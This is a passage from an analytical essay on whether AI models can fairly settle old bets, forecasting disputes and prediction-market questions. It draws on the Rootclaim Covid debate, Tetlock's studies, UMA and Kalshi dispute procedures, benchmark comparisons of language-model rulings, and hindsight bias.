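| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| A gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad | An expert he relied on may have exaggerated the difficulty |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | He still thought he was right |
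| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive much further than that in their lives |

He had relied on other people's descriptions of MATH and only read the problems after a Google model did unexpectedly well on them. At that point he attributed the result to the benchmark being easy rather than the models being good. But in a later comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that his timelines were simply too long and that he hadn't thought carefully about the milestones.

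Even so, losing the bet didn't refute most of what he believed. Barnett had always expected AI to do well on tests long before it transformed the world, and he moved his estimate for the transformation only from about 2070 to 2047. The other side's refusals weren't informative either because, as one commenter pointed out, someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance has no reason to accept an even bet on a related question. An AI arbiter judging the original dispute could use the seven milestones as evidence, but it would have to decide how strongly each one bears on the danger.

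Precise terms don't remove the need for a judge. If anyone disputed whether a robot met the terms of their bet, Barnett and Besiroglu planned to email the first author on the paper about the robot, who would have had an obvious motive to say yes. One prospective bettor wanted to cancel the bet if the major AI companies deliberately slowed down. Then OpenAI revealed that it had spent months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, and he couldn't say whether that counted as a deliberate slowdown.

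The thing a question measures may also disappear. Epoch AI graded 421 people's forecasts about AI in 2025. One question was whether OpenAI would raise its rating from medium to high for the risk that its models could manipulate people. OpenAI dropped that risk category in April, so the question never got an answer.

### A debate before hired judges

The closest human equivalent to an AI arbiter is a debate about the origin of Covid-19, in which the two sides had to find judges because there was no source that both would accept. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, founded Rootclaim, which analyses contested questions by multiplying likelihood ratios for each piece of evidence. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that the virus had leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Peter Miller, a programmer and physics student, accepted the bet and argued that the virus had passed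 from animals to people at a market in the city.

Rootclaim's published rules require both sides to deposit the money before they start. *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's account on Astral Codex Ten, describes the debate. The two men advertised for judges and agreed on a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in immunology and an applied mathematician with experience in virology. Each judge received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work. The debate had three sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus and how to combine the evidence. In each session, both sides spoke for an hour and a half and then answered questions for three hours. The judges gave separate verdicts and could have declared a draw, but both ruled for Miller. One explained his decision in 10,000 words and the other in 30,000.

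Miller had thought each judge was 80% likely to side with him. If the judges' errors were independent, the chance that both would rule against him was 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. But both would watch the same debate, and Miller's main fear was that he would be too nervous to argue well. That would have hurt him with both judges, so the true risk was probably higher. A panel of AI judges has the same weakness if they all read the same one-sided file.

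Wilf accepted the result of the bet but not the judges' reasoning. His main complaint, in *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (Wilf, 2024), was that when the judges couldn't decide between the sides, they took something like an average, which favoured whoever had given the more extreme numbers. Miller put the chance that a leaked virus would first show up at the market at 1 in 10,000, roughly the share of Wuhan's people who worked there. Wilf's best evidence was the furin cleavage site, an unusual feature of the virus that helps it infect human airways. He said he could have put the chance of its evolving naturally at 1 in a million, but he used 1 in 20 to allow for mistakes in his own reasoning.

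To see how much this could matter, suppose these are the only two pieces of evidence and each is what the other theory would lead us to expect. If we take Miller's figure at face value and use Wilf's cautious one, the odds are 10,000/20, or 500 to 1, for the market. If we take both at face value, they are 1,000,000/10,000, or 100 to 1, for the laboratory. Now suppose Miller also allows for a 5% chance that his reasoning is flawed, in which case the market would be a 1-in-10 location. His figure becomes about 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, or 1 in 200. With Wilf's cautious figure, the odds are then 200/20, or 10 to 1, for the market.

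So an arbiter has to make the same allowance for error on both sides, whatever the parties have done. It isn't clear that this would have changed the verdict in Wilf's case. Both judges said they relied mainly on ordinary reasoning and used the calculation as a supplement, and one doubted that the calculation was an appropriate method.

The calculations give little reason to trust the method. Alexander compared six people's final odds, including those of both debaters, both judges and himself, and the highest was about 10^23 times the lowest. Miller's were the most extreme, though according to Astral Codex Ten's later post *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, he meant them as a joke at Rootclaim's expense. Without the two debaters, the odds still differed by a factor of 50, and a factor of 16 is enough to turn an 80% chance of a leak into a 20% chance.

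Wilf also objected that Miller's skill as a debater had hidden the larger picture. Miller could recall almost any study and had slides ready for almost any challenge, and Wilf said that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone. Wilf would prefer a written debate, with more chances to find out what the judges are thinking and correct them. An AI arbiter makes both easy, since it can work from documents and show each side a draft of its verdict. Alexander liked Wilf's suggestions but doubted that they would have changed the result. He thought that only Miller's evidence had held up under questioning.

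The origin of Covid is still disputed. Weissman (2026), in *An Article in Science on Wet-Market Covid Origins is Unreliable*, criticizes one of the main studies behind the market theory. If stronger evidence appears, an arbiter could reach a different verdict from the judges, even if the judges assessed the evidence they had well.

### What experts say when they are wrong

The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts respond to failed predictions. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth speeding up, slowing down or staying about the same, and the experts gave each answer a probability. Tetlock had set the boundaries between the answers in advance, so he could score the forecasts without interpreting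 them.

On average, the experts did little or no better than someone who gave all three answers the same probability. The experts who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", did better than the "hedgehogs", who explained most things with one big theory.

For some questions, Tetlock also asked experts for the probabilities that Ana and Ben never wrote down: how likely each outcome was if the expert's own view of the situation was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He could then calculate how much each expert's confidence should change. Experts who had been right became more confident by roughly the right amount. Those who had been wrong usually had an explanation, and they lowered their confidence much less than they should have, given their own earlier estimates.

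Tetlock lists seven such defences, most of which a fair arbiter should sometimes accept. The most respectable is that the conditions for the prediction were not met. An economist who says a reform will revive a country's economy can fairly object if the government drops the reform after two months. The arbiter should check that the condition was in the original prediction, or so obvious that nobody would have bothered to state it. If it was, the arbiter should treat the prediction as untested rather than true.

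The fact that an event almost happened should never change the ruling on whether it did, but it can matter for judging a forecaster's calibration. In 1995, Quebec's separatists lost their referendum on independence with 49.4% of the vote. Someone who had given them a 60% chance of winning was wrong about the result but doesn't look badly overconfident. Near misses are harder to establish when there is no vote count. For example, one could argue that the Communist Party would have kept power if the plotters of the failed 1991 Soviet coup had been more decisive, but it is hard to show how close they came. The arbiter should also ask whether the forecasters who were right were almost wrong, because Tetlock found that experts who had been right seldom raised that possibility.

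"Only the timing was off" is a fair defence when the date was incidental to the prediction. Suppose one technology takes twelve years to replace another. Someone who predicted about ten years understood most of what mattered, but someone who predicted two may have misjudged the main obstacle. An arbiter can accept some delay, but it needs a limit, because a prediction can never fail if its date can always move back. The arbiter should set that limit from the original text.

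An expert may also blame an outside shock that nobody could have foreseen. That can explain why a sound analysis led to a wrong forecast, but a long-range forecast should already allow for surprises, and someone who says 99% has left almost no room for them. Experts may also say that unlikely things sometimes happen. This could explain any single miss on a forecast below 100%, but it quickly becomes less believable as the misses add up. A calibrated forecaster would get five independent 80% predictions all wrong only about once in 3,000 attempts.

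Some experts said they had made the right mistake, for instance because overestimating a hostile country is safer than underestimating it. That may justify their advice, but it doesn't make their probability correct. The weakest defence is that politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast. An expert who believed that beforehand should have given all three answers similar probabilities.

Tetlock responded to these arguments by recalculating the scores with various allowances, including partial credit for predictions that had almost come true or might still do so. The allowances helped the hedgehogs most and narrowed the gap between them and the foxes. An AI arbiter could likewise report its verdict with and without each defence, so that readers can see whether the defence changes the result.

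### Why payment is easier to settle than belief

In all these cases, people committed themselves before they knew the result. The bettors signed or published their terms, and Tetlock's experts put numbers on their forecasts. It was also clear who would decide, even when it was the losers, as with Hawking and Thorne.

Disputes stay unsettled when the two sides can't agree on who should judge them. Wilf had also arranged a debate about vaccines with the businessman Steve Kirsch, but Astral Codex Ten reports that a year later they were still choosing judges. The same article describes a group of Holocaust deniers who offered $50,000 for proof that the Holocaust had happened and made themselves the judges. They rejected the testimony of an Auschwitz survivor, who sued them and won. An AI arbiter has an advantage here if both sides would accept it more readily than they would accept each other's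 experts.

Agreeing on a judge gets people to pay when they lose, but they don't necessarily change their minds. Hawking paid in 1997 without giving up his view of naked singularities. Rootclaim ended its debate with a higher probability for a laboratory leak than it had started with. The verdict and the arguments may persuade observers more. Alexander, who followed the debate, went from about 50% to 90% for an animal origin.

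## Disputed prediction markets and how AI models rule on them

Traders on prediction markets are strangers who may have millions of dollars at stake, so the markets can't leave the verdict to the losers, as Hawking and Thorne did. Each platform therefore has a standing procedure for deciding what happened. These procedures have produced many rulings, and researchers have begun giving AI models the same questions to see whether the models reach the same answers.

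### How Polymarket settles a dispute

Polymarket refers its disputes to UMA, a service that runs on a blockchain and whose tokens anyone can buy. A ruling can take up to four steps:

1. Someone proposes an outcome and posts a bond, typically $750. According to Polymarket's documentation, anyone can do this. But in August 2025 UMA approved a version that takes proposals only from a whitelist of experienced users, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*.
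2. Anyone then has two hours to dispute the proposal by posting a bond of their own. If nobody does, the market pays out, and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward.
3. After a first dispute, the process starts again with a new proposal. The trading site NexusFi explains that this lets users correct an obvious mistake, or get past a frivolous dispute, without a vote.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, UMA's token holders vote. They submit sealed votes and reveal them later, and the side with more tokens wins.

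*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that users dispute only about 1.5% of proposals and that a vote takes two to four days. Voters who choose the losing outcome forfeit some of their tokens, and nobody outside the vote decides what really happened. A voter who wants to keep their tokens should therefore vote for whatever outcome they expect to win. This will usually be the true one if the facts are plain, but may be whatever the largest holders want if the facts are unclear.

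The Wall Street Journal found in May 2026 that nine wallets (blockchain accounts) control nearly half of the voting power in Polymarket disputes, according to Gensyn's *Credibly Neutral AI Oracles*. The Journal linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket trading accounts. In more than 300 disputes over a year, someone voted on a market they had money in. Gensyn develops AI-settled markets and has an interest in making UMA look bad, but Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (2026) similarly reports that the ten largest wallets hold over half of the votes in most disputes.

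Gensyn's worst example is a market on whether Ukraine would sign a minerals deal with the United States before April 2025. One holder with more than a quarter of UMA's tokens forced a Yes ruling, although there was no evidence of a deal, and $7 million in bets settled on it. A share that size can decide a vote because many holders don't vote, and anyone who expects the big holder to win has a reason to vote the same way.

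UMA votes settle growing sums, including about $1 billion of Polymarket contracts in April 2026. *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports on a lawsuit alleging that the process is open to manipulation.

### What other institutions do

Kalshi, which American regulators supervise, makes its own rulings. Its staff check each outcome against sources named in the contract, and an Outcome Review Committee handles ambiguous cases. This is quick, and traders know who is responsible for a bad ruling. Kalshi wrongly settled some markets on how many games American football teams would win, and paid the rightful winners after screenshots of the complaints went viral, according to *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?*.

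Polymarket and Kalshi can reach different verdicts on the same event. Both had markets on who would perform at the 2026 Super Bowl, where the rapper Cardi B danced and mouthed lyrics in the background of the halftime show without a microphone. The law firm Steptoe describes what followed in *It's Not on the House*. Polymarket ruled that she had performed. Kalshi's rules excluded dancing without singing or playing an instrument, but it was unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi used a clause that gives it discretion in such cases and paid everyone at the last traded price, 26 cents on the dollar for Yes and 74 cents for No. One trader who had bet on Yes complained to the regulator and asked for about $3,700.

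Kalshi's payout resembles the degree of truth q in the case of Ana and Ben, with q = 0.26. But the number came from traders guessing how Kalshi would rule, so it measured their uncertainty about Kalshi's judgment as well as about the meaning of "perform". An arbiter that reports a q of 0.26 should be able to list the readings of "perform" it weighed.

Metaculus, where people forecast for points, can annul a bad question so that nobody's forecast counts. Bosse and colleagues report that it has annulled about 8% of its questions. An AI arbiter needs this option too, though annulling a claim discards whatever the forecasters got right.

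Financial markets have a similar problem with credit default swaps, contracts that pay out if a company or country defaults on its debts. The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) runs committees of banks and investment firms that vote on whether a default has happened. The members know the subject far better than a random token holder, but they may trade the contracts they rule on. According to the crypto news site ForkLog, ISDA has struggled with settlement problems for years.

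### Letter and spirit

*Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) describes UMA's best-known dispute, which was over a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would appear in a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He came to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this a suit, while others objected that he wore no tie and that the pieces didn't match. The market drew over $200 million in trades. Users proposed and disputed both answers before UMA's token holders ruled No.

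Anyone who wanted to know whether Zelensky would put aside the military-style clothes he had worn since the Russian invasion would probably have said Yes after seeing the photographs. But there was also a reasonable case for No. Gensyn reports that voters cited an earlier ruling that a similar outfit was not a suit, which traders could have looked up before they bet. UMA's co-founder denied that anyone had manipulated the vote. But voters may hold bets on the answer, so losing traders can't tell whether a vote reflects an honest reading of "suit" or a wish to profit.

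Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, reports on a June 2026 dispute over the word "permanent". The market required a permanent peace deal with Iran. Negotiators had reached an interim agreement, and traders disagreed about whether it was enough.

The dispute over Venezuela's 2024 presidential election was about whom to believe rather than what "win" meant. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The political scientist Andrew Hall, quoted by ForkLog, asks whether a market on such an election should follow the official result or the consensus of credible reports. Using the official count makes the ruling predictable, even if the count is fraudulent. Using credible reports comes closer to answering what most people wanted to know, but someone has to decide which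 reports are credible.

Relying on a single source also gives people a reason to tamper with it. Hall mentions an allegation that someone altered a map of the war in Ukraine to settle a market on territory. In April 2026, a market on the temperature in Paris used one airport sensor, whose readings contradicted every other source in the city. One trader won over $21,000, and Gensyn reports that the authorities are looking into whether someone heated the sensor, perhaps with a hairdryer.

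Prediction markets have good reason to follow the exact wording of a contract. Strangers trade on the text alone, so a judge who rules by its intent takes money from people who read the rules carefully. When two people have argued for years, however, the rest of their correspondence shows what each meant, and neither paid for particular wording. An AI arbiter settling such an argument should therefore give more weight to intended meaning than a market would.

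Sometimes the parties to a dispute meant different things by the same words. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, by Hall's group, describes an English case about an 1863 contract for cotton arriving "ex Peerless from Bombay". Two ships called Peerless made that voyage, and the buyers meant the one that left in October while the seller meant the one that left in December. The court held that there had never been an agreement, because both meanings were equally reasonable. An arbiter could likewise find that the two sides of a debate had never agreed on the question they were answering.

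### Comparing models with UMA's voters

Wen and colleagues tested whether AI models would rule as UMA did. They downloaded the records of about 140,000 Polymarket events in October 2025 and found 558 that users had disputed, of which 259 had a final ruling. Five models with web search judged each of the 259 three times, and the majority answer counted.

| Model | Agreement with UMA | Same answer in all three runs |
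|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

The scores measure agreement with UMA, which isn't the same as being right, though the best ones look impressive for disputed markets. If UMA ruled correctly in 90% of disputes, a perfect judge would score only 90%, while a judge that repeated all of UMA's mistakes would score 100%. Wen and colleagues hope that AI could reduce bias and manipulation in the voting, yet their measure would count a model as wrong if it disagreed with a manipulated vote. DeepSeek's model disagreed with UMA in 27 markets. A panel of people with no money at stake could have ruled on those 27, and their rulings would have been better evidence of the model's accuracy than the other 232 markets are.

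It is also hard to know what score a judge would get by always answering No. In the questions that Bosse and colleagues generated, 71% of the answers were No. If the disputed markets had a similar share, such a judge would have matched the weakest of the five models.

The other weakness is that the models may have had access to the answers. Wen and colleagues told them to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but a search engine could still return later articles about the result, and the models may have already learned it in training. Two versions of GPT-4o, the oldest model in the test, scored lowest. The newer models may have done better because their training data included more of the outcomes, or because they are more capable.

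Even a search that kept to the time limit could find the market's price. Late in a dispute, the price largely reflects how traders expect the token holders to vote, so a model that used it would be copying the traders' forecast of the ruling. The experiment gives good evidence that newer models can predict how a dispute will be resolved, but much weaker evidence that they can work out the correct ruling.

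### Finding bad wording before the dispute

Wen and colleagues also tested whether models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They paired 549 disputed markets with 549 undisputed ones and gave four models only the rules and dates, plus a dozen worked examples. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time, DeepSeek V3.1 54%, Qwen Max 47% and GPT-4o 40%. They concluded that disputes come mainly from messy events and conflicting reports, and that clear wording makes little difference.

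Hall's group got a much better result by a less direct method. They listed ten possible flaws in contracts, such as failing to name a source, and had GPT-4.1 score about 10,000 contracts from 0 to 3 on each. They then trained a statistical model to predict disputes from the ten scores. Given one contract that ended in a dispute and one that didn't, the model picks out the disputed one about three times in four. The group also turned its predictions into grades like bond ratings, and contracts graded CCC were 3.4 times as likely to end in a dispute as those graded A. The flaws that best predicted disputes were a vague central question, uncertainty about which person or thing counts, and the lack of a named source.

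The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues asked the models for a prediction outright, whereas Hall's group used past disputes to learn which flaws matter. Hall's group also left out disputes that UMA dismissed because someone had proposed an outcome too early, which has little to do with wording. Their result could still be inflated, because GPT-4.1 may have been exposed to reports of famous disputes such as the Zelensky one, and the group plans to repeat the test on contracts that haven't resolved yet. They also point out that rules may be hard to write for events that are hard to call, in which case better wording would prevent fewer disputes than the figures suggest.

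Two people who want a future arbiter to judge their argument could run this kind of check on what they have written, while they are still around to clarify any ambiguous wording.

### Why a panel of models makes the same mistakes

A natural way to improve on one AI judge is to have several vote. Kota tested this on 1,189 Kalshi questions from markets that closed in or after May 2025, after the models' training cutoffs. Three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, received the same web pages, up to ten per question. A date filter removed anything published more than a day after the market's resolution date, which is a firmer limit than an instruction.

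Alone, the models were right between 81.2% and 82.4% of the time. A majority vote reached 82.9%, and a vote weighted by each model's stated confidence reached 83.4%. The weighted vote got only twelve more questions right than the best single model, so the gain could be luck.

If three judges are each right with probability p and make their mistakes independently, a majority is right with probability

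p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each model were right with probability 0.82 and their errors were independent, the panel's majority vote would be right with probability of about 0.91. The panel fell far short of this because its members often got the same questions wrong. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 would mean independent errors and 1 would mean identical ones. When DeepSeek's model was wrong, Meta's was also wrong 77% of the time.

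Judges with these error rates would all be wrong on about seven of the 1,189 questions if their errors were independent. Kota's figures imply that they were all wrong on 114, which is over half of the majority vote's 203 errors. No method of counting votes could have corrected those 114 errors.

Adding more models of the same kind wouldn't help much. When each pair of judges has correlation r, the average vote of n judges is about as informative as the average vote of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. With r = 0.6, three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges, and a hundred are equivalent to about 1.7.

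Kota's examples suggest that the models' errors coincide because the models take the absence of a report as a sign that nothing happened. One question was whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of a television show. He did, but none of the ten pages mentioned it, and all three models answered No. Another was whether a stock index would pass a certain level. It did, but the models had only old forecasts, and all three again answered No. Some of the correlation comes from giving the models the same pages, as with Miller's two judges, who watched the same debate. Separate searches might reduce it, but Kota didn't test that.

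Kota also had the models read one another's reasoning and answer again. Accuracy was only about 76%, which Kota attributes to confident but wrong models persuading the others, partly through sycophancy. The results don't support this explanation, because reading the other answers changed only 88 of 3,567 responses, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. The models must have been averaging about 76% before they saw each other's reasoning, compared with 82% when they worked alone, so something else differed between the two runs, perhaps the prompts. The experiment does show that discussion didn't make the models reliable on hard questions. On the 58 questions where they agreed only after reading one another's arguments, they were right 57% of the time.

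Voting was more useful for finding doubtful cases. When the panel split, the majority was right only 58% of the time. When all three agreed and their average confidence was high, they were right 97.9% of the time, with twelve errors in 563 questions (47% of the total). Kota suggests settling those questions automatically and sending the rest to people.

Accuracy also varied widely by subject. The weighted vote was right on 93% of sports questions and 91% of election questions, but on only 66% of cryptocurrency questions and 58% of questions about companies. A few of the errors may be Kalshi's, since its rulings served as the answer key.

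### A resolver that rarely gives up

Bosse and colleagues resolved their 1,499 questions by having three AI agents research each one on the web. All three used Google's Gemini 3 Pro, but one had a different prompt. When they disagreed, which happened on 131 questions, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The two agents with the same prompt disagreed with each other 70 times, and each disagreed with the third about 100 times, so changing the prompt produced more disagreement than running the same prompt again.

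An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the rulings, spending an average of 13 minutes on each, and found four mistakes. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. Kota's panel did much worse. Bosse's agents could search for themselves and used newer models, but the questions were also clearer. From 14,073 drafts, the system kept only those that its own checkers rated "great" for clarity and "very certainly" possible to resolve.

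Two of the four mistakes were failures to annul a question. The expert thought three of the 100 questions had no valid answer, because the named sources had never published the data, and the system had annulled only one of them. It annulled five of all 1,499 questions, but should have annulled several dozen if the expert's sample is typical. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none, because they tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the source was allowed.

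The models also struggled to tell whether something had happened when few people would have reported it. One question was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got it wrong, because the answer was in a database and a lack of search results proved nothing. Another was whether a government website had listed any new grants in a certain period. Gemini looked at the current page and its "last updated" date. Opus, with some prompts, found copies of the page from the right period in an internet archive. An arbiter looking back over twenty years would constantly need to find old copies of pages in this way.

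### AI in actual rulings

Several companies have started using AI in their ruling process, mostly in peripheral roles. Kalshi has built an agent called Harrison, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, to test the wording of its contracts, according to The Paypers' *Kalshi develops AI agent to test prediction market contracts*. UMA has a bot that works out answers for about half a cent each and can return "too early" when there isn't enough evidence. Kota puts the bot's accuracy at about 78% overall and up to 95% on clear-cut events, but gives roughly 90% in another passage. One part of the bot compares its answers with live Polymarket prices, so its rulings aren't independent of what traders believe.

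Bulusu (2026), in *AI models ‘limit’ human bias in prediction market settlement process*, reports that Delphi, an application on Gensyn's network, uses AI models to settle markets. Gensyn also proposes that an AI model should make the first ruling in systems like UMA's, and token holders should need a large majority to overturn it. Like Hall, Gensyn suggests fixing the model and prompt before trading opens so that bets can't influence the ruling.

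Suppose the AI is wrong with probability ε and overturning its ruling takes a share α of the votes. When the AI is right, an attacker needs α of the votes to impose a false answer. When it is wrong, an attacker needs only a little over 1 − α to block the correction. Gensyn weights each danger by how often it arises, giving (1 − ε)(1 − α) and εα, and shows that the larger of the two is smallest when α = 1 − ε. For an AI that errs 5% of the time, the threshold would be a 95% majority.

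The weak point is the 5% of cases in which the AI is wrong, because anyone with slightly more than 5% of the votes could then keep the mistake from being overturned. Nine wallets hold nearly half of UMA's voting power, about 5% each on average, so some of them could probably do this alone. Gensyn also acknowledges that the calculation assumes there is a fact to discover, which may not hold for a question like whether Zelensky wore a suit.

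### From dated questions to vague ones

Much of an arbiter's work on a vague claim is answering narrow questions about specific times. To judge whether driverless cars were "common" in 2025, it must find out how many rides each company provided, and where. There is good evidence that AI can do this. At a 95% success rate, an arbiter that looks up twenty such facts will get one wrong on average, and if its errors are independent, it will get all twenty right only about 36% of the time. One wrong number would not change most verdicts, and the parties could check the few facts that matter most.

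Treating a lack of evidence as a No is more worrying over long periods, because web pages disappear and nobody may have measured what the forecaster described. An arbiter that does this would favour forecasters who predicted little change. It should estimate how likely it would be to find a report if the event had occurred. A war would certainly have left records, but a gradual change in how small firms use software might not have.

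The tests provide the least evidence about how well models choose among readings of a claim, which is the step that makes vague claims difficult to judge. Bosse and colleagues filtered out ambiguous questions before the test, and Kalshi's questions come with written criteria. The disputed Polymarket cases are closer to vague claims, but nearly a third of them are about sports, and users can dispute a proposal just because it came too early. The models' reluctance to annul is a bad sign, since an arbiter of old arguments will face many claims that deserve no definite verdict.

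An arbiter could reasonably decline to rule when its panel of models disagrees, given how badly Kota's models did when they split. Agreement would be less reassuring than it was for Kalshi's questions, because three models that learned the word "common" from much the same text might all take it to mean a large share of trips, even if Ana meant something else in 2015.

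## Grading old debates when the outcome is known

Settling a prediction market requires only knowing what happened. People who return to an old debate also want to know who understood the matter better at the time, and by then the judge usually knows the outcome. The judge needs that knowledge to decide whether a prediction came true, but it can distort the judge's view of how reasonable the prediction was.

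### Ten-year-old forum threads

The closest trial of an AI arbiter so far used a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy built in a few hours in December 2025. It had a language model grade discussions from ten years earlier on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers and start-up founders. The program downloaded the 30 front-page articles for each day of December 2015, along with the readers' comments, and sent each article and its thread to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Thinking in a separate query. The 930 queries took about an hour and cost about $58.

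The prompt specified six outputs: a summary of the article and discussion, an account of what had happened to the topic since, awards for the most prescient and most wrong comments, any other notable points, letter grades for individual commenters, and a score from 0 to 10 for how interesting the thread was in retrospect. Karpathy then averaged each person's grades and published a ranking.

The model therefore did all its work as arbiter in a single query. The prompt didn't include instructions to quote the prediction being graded, estimate the commenter's confidence, or consider how likely the outcome had looked in 2015. A commenter who had correctly guessed a 50-50 outcome could get the same A as one who had worked out something that almost everybody else missed.

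When Hacker News users discussed the project, the top comment came from jasonthorsness, who had built a tool that replays old threads in the order people posted. Posting order matters for grading because the second person to make a good point may only be repeating the first. Other users doubted the grades.

One worry was that safe claims would score well. A user called 8organicbits noted that "the sun will rise tomorrow" would rank highest on accuracy, the same problem Alexander raised about forecasters' records. Another, emaro, feared that this would push people towards safe, boring positions. But handoflixue, who had looked at a couple of threads, found that the top comments were usually bold, and that some of the worst grades went to people who had declared that nothing interesting ever happens. Nobody counted, so it isn't clear which pattern is more common.

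The model also graded remarks that were not predictions. A user called kbenson had deliberately avoided making predictions on the site and was surprised to be graded anyway. Another user, tptacek, ranked near the top, but in one of the threads that earned him an A+, he had written only one comment, about a sentence long.

TrainedMonkey compared the project with grading people who recommend shares. A share tip is a clear prediction, and the share price shows whether it was right. With an ordinary comment, someone has to decide what it predicted and whether that happened. GPT-5.1 made both judgments, and Karpathy's write-up describes no comparison with human grades and no second run to see whether the grades changed. He spent a few hours browsing the results, and for the first thread he tried, he preferred the model's analysis to his own. The project is good evidence that grading is cheap,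 but nobody has measured the grades' accuracy.

Luck also distorts the ranking. If 1,000 people each get three grades, with a one-in-five chance of an A each time, about eight will get straight As by chance. Karpathy used an "imdb-style" average, a type that pulls people with few grades towards the middle. This reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct for a model that consistently gives high marks to the wrong kind of comment.

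### Repeating a human scoring of Asimov

There is a small direct comparison between human and AI scoring of old predictions. In 2022, the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky commissioned the firm Arb Research to score the predictions of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted to know whether anyone could predict the future fifty years ahead. The work took about eight person-weeks, five of them spent collecting data.

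In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer repeated part of Arb's evaluation, using language models on one newspaper article by Asimov. The models had to find the predictions about technology and score each one on Arb's scale, with 2 points for clearly right, 1 for ambiguous or nearly right, and 0 for clearly wrong. Spicer couldn't compute a Brier score because Asimov hadn't given probabilities.

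Finding the predictions consistently was difficult. GPT-4o found from 6 to 17 in the same article, even with settings meant to make its answers repeatable. The reasoning model o1 was steadier, finding 12 to 17. In a run that Spicer considered representative, the model listed 15 predictions and Arb listed 14. Ten of the predictions on Arb's list matched ones on the model's list, and seven of those ten got the same score.

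Most of the missing predictions have harmless explanations. Two were about birth rates, which the model may not have counted as technology. Spicer thinks the model merged two others, about a space station and a return to the moon, with other predictions about space. The model also tended to split and combine claims differently from Arb and to word them more specifically. These differences can change a score, since a specific version of a vague claim is easier to call wrong. The models' scores were generally harsher than Arb's.

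With so small a sample, seven agreements out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%. Spicer had also adjusted the prompt several times to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so some of the agreement comes from tuning. He expects more examples in the prompt to raise agreement to about 90%, but a model could copy Arb's standards that well even if they were wrong.

Spicer automated only the finding and scoring of predictions, so even perfect automation would have saved at most three of Arb's eight weeks. He didn't rate how difficult each prediction had been, which he expected to be trickier to automate. An arbiter has to consider difficulty, because otherwise it would give the same credit for a bold forecast as for an obvious one.

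### Hindsight bias and outcome bias

To judge how difficult a prediction was, the arbiter has to estimate how likely the outcome looked beforehand. People who already know the outcome do this badly. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated the problem in 1975 by giving people a short account of a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He asked them how likely each of four endings had been, given only the facts in the account. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those he had told that the British won gave it 57%. Groups he told that a different ending had happened also rated that ending more likely than people who hadn't heard it did.

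In a second experiment, he asked people to answer as they would have if they hadn't known the ending, but this made little difference. Hindsight bias is one of the better-established findings in psychology. A review found more than 800 articles on it, according to *Complexity in simulation-based education*, and researchers have observed it in courtrooms, medical diagnosis and financial forecasting.

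Outcome bias is a related mistake that can occur even when the judge knows the right probabilities. In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey asked students to rate a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and probably lengthen his life, but 8% of patients died from it. In some versions of the story the operation succeeded, and in others the patient died. The students rated the decision as better when the patient lived, although the doctor had known the same things in both versions.

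We can sometimes reasonably learn about a decision from its result. If we don't know what the doctor knew, a death is some evidence that he missed something. A long record of results is also the only way to measure calibration. But the students were wrong to use the outcome, because the story had already given them everything the doctor knew.

Hindsight bias can also lead an arbiter to underestimate how strongly an outcome favours one view over another. In the example of Ana and Ben, the outcome had a probability of 0.1 under Ana's view and 0.4 under Ben's, a likelihood ratio of 4 in favour of Ben's view. If knowing the outcome makes it seem 0.2 more likely under both views, the probabilities become 0.3 and 0.6, and the ratio falls to 2. The arbiter would then give Ben too little credit, even though the bias raised both probabilities by the same amount.

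### How models react to a known outcome

Language models may have the same biases as people, because they learned from human writing, much of it written after the events it describes. The evidence so far is mixed, and results vary greatly with the model and how it learned the outcome.

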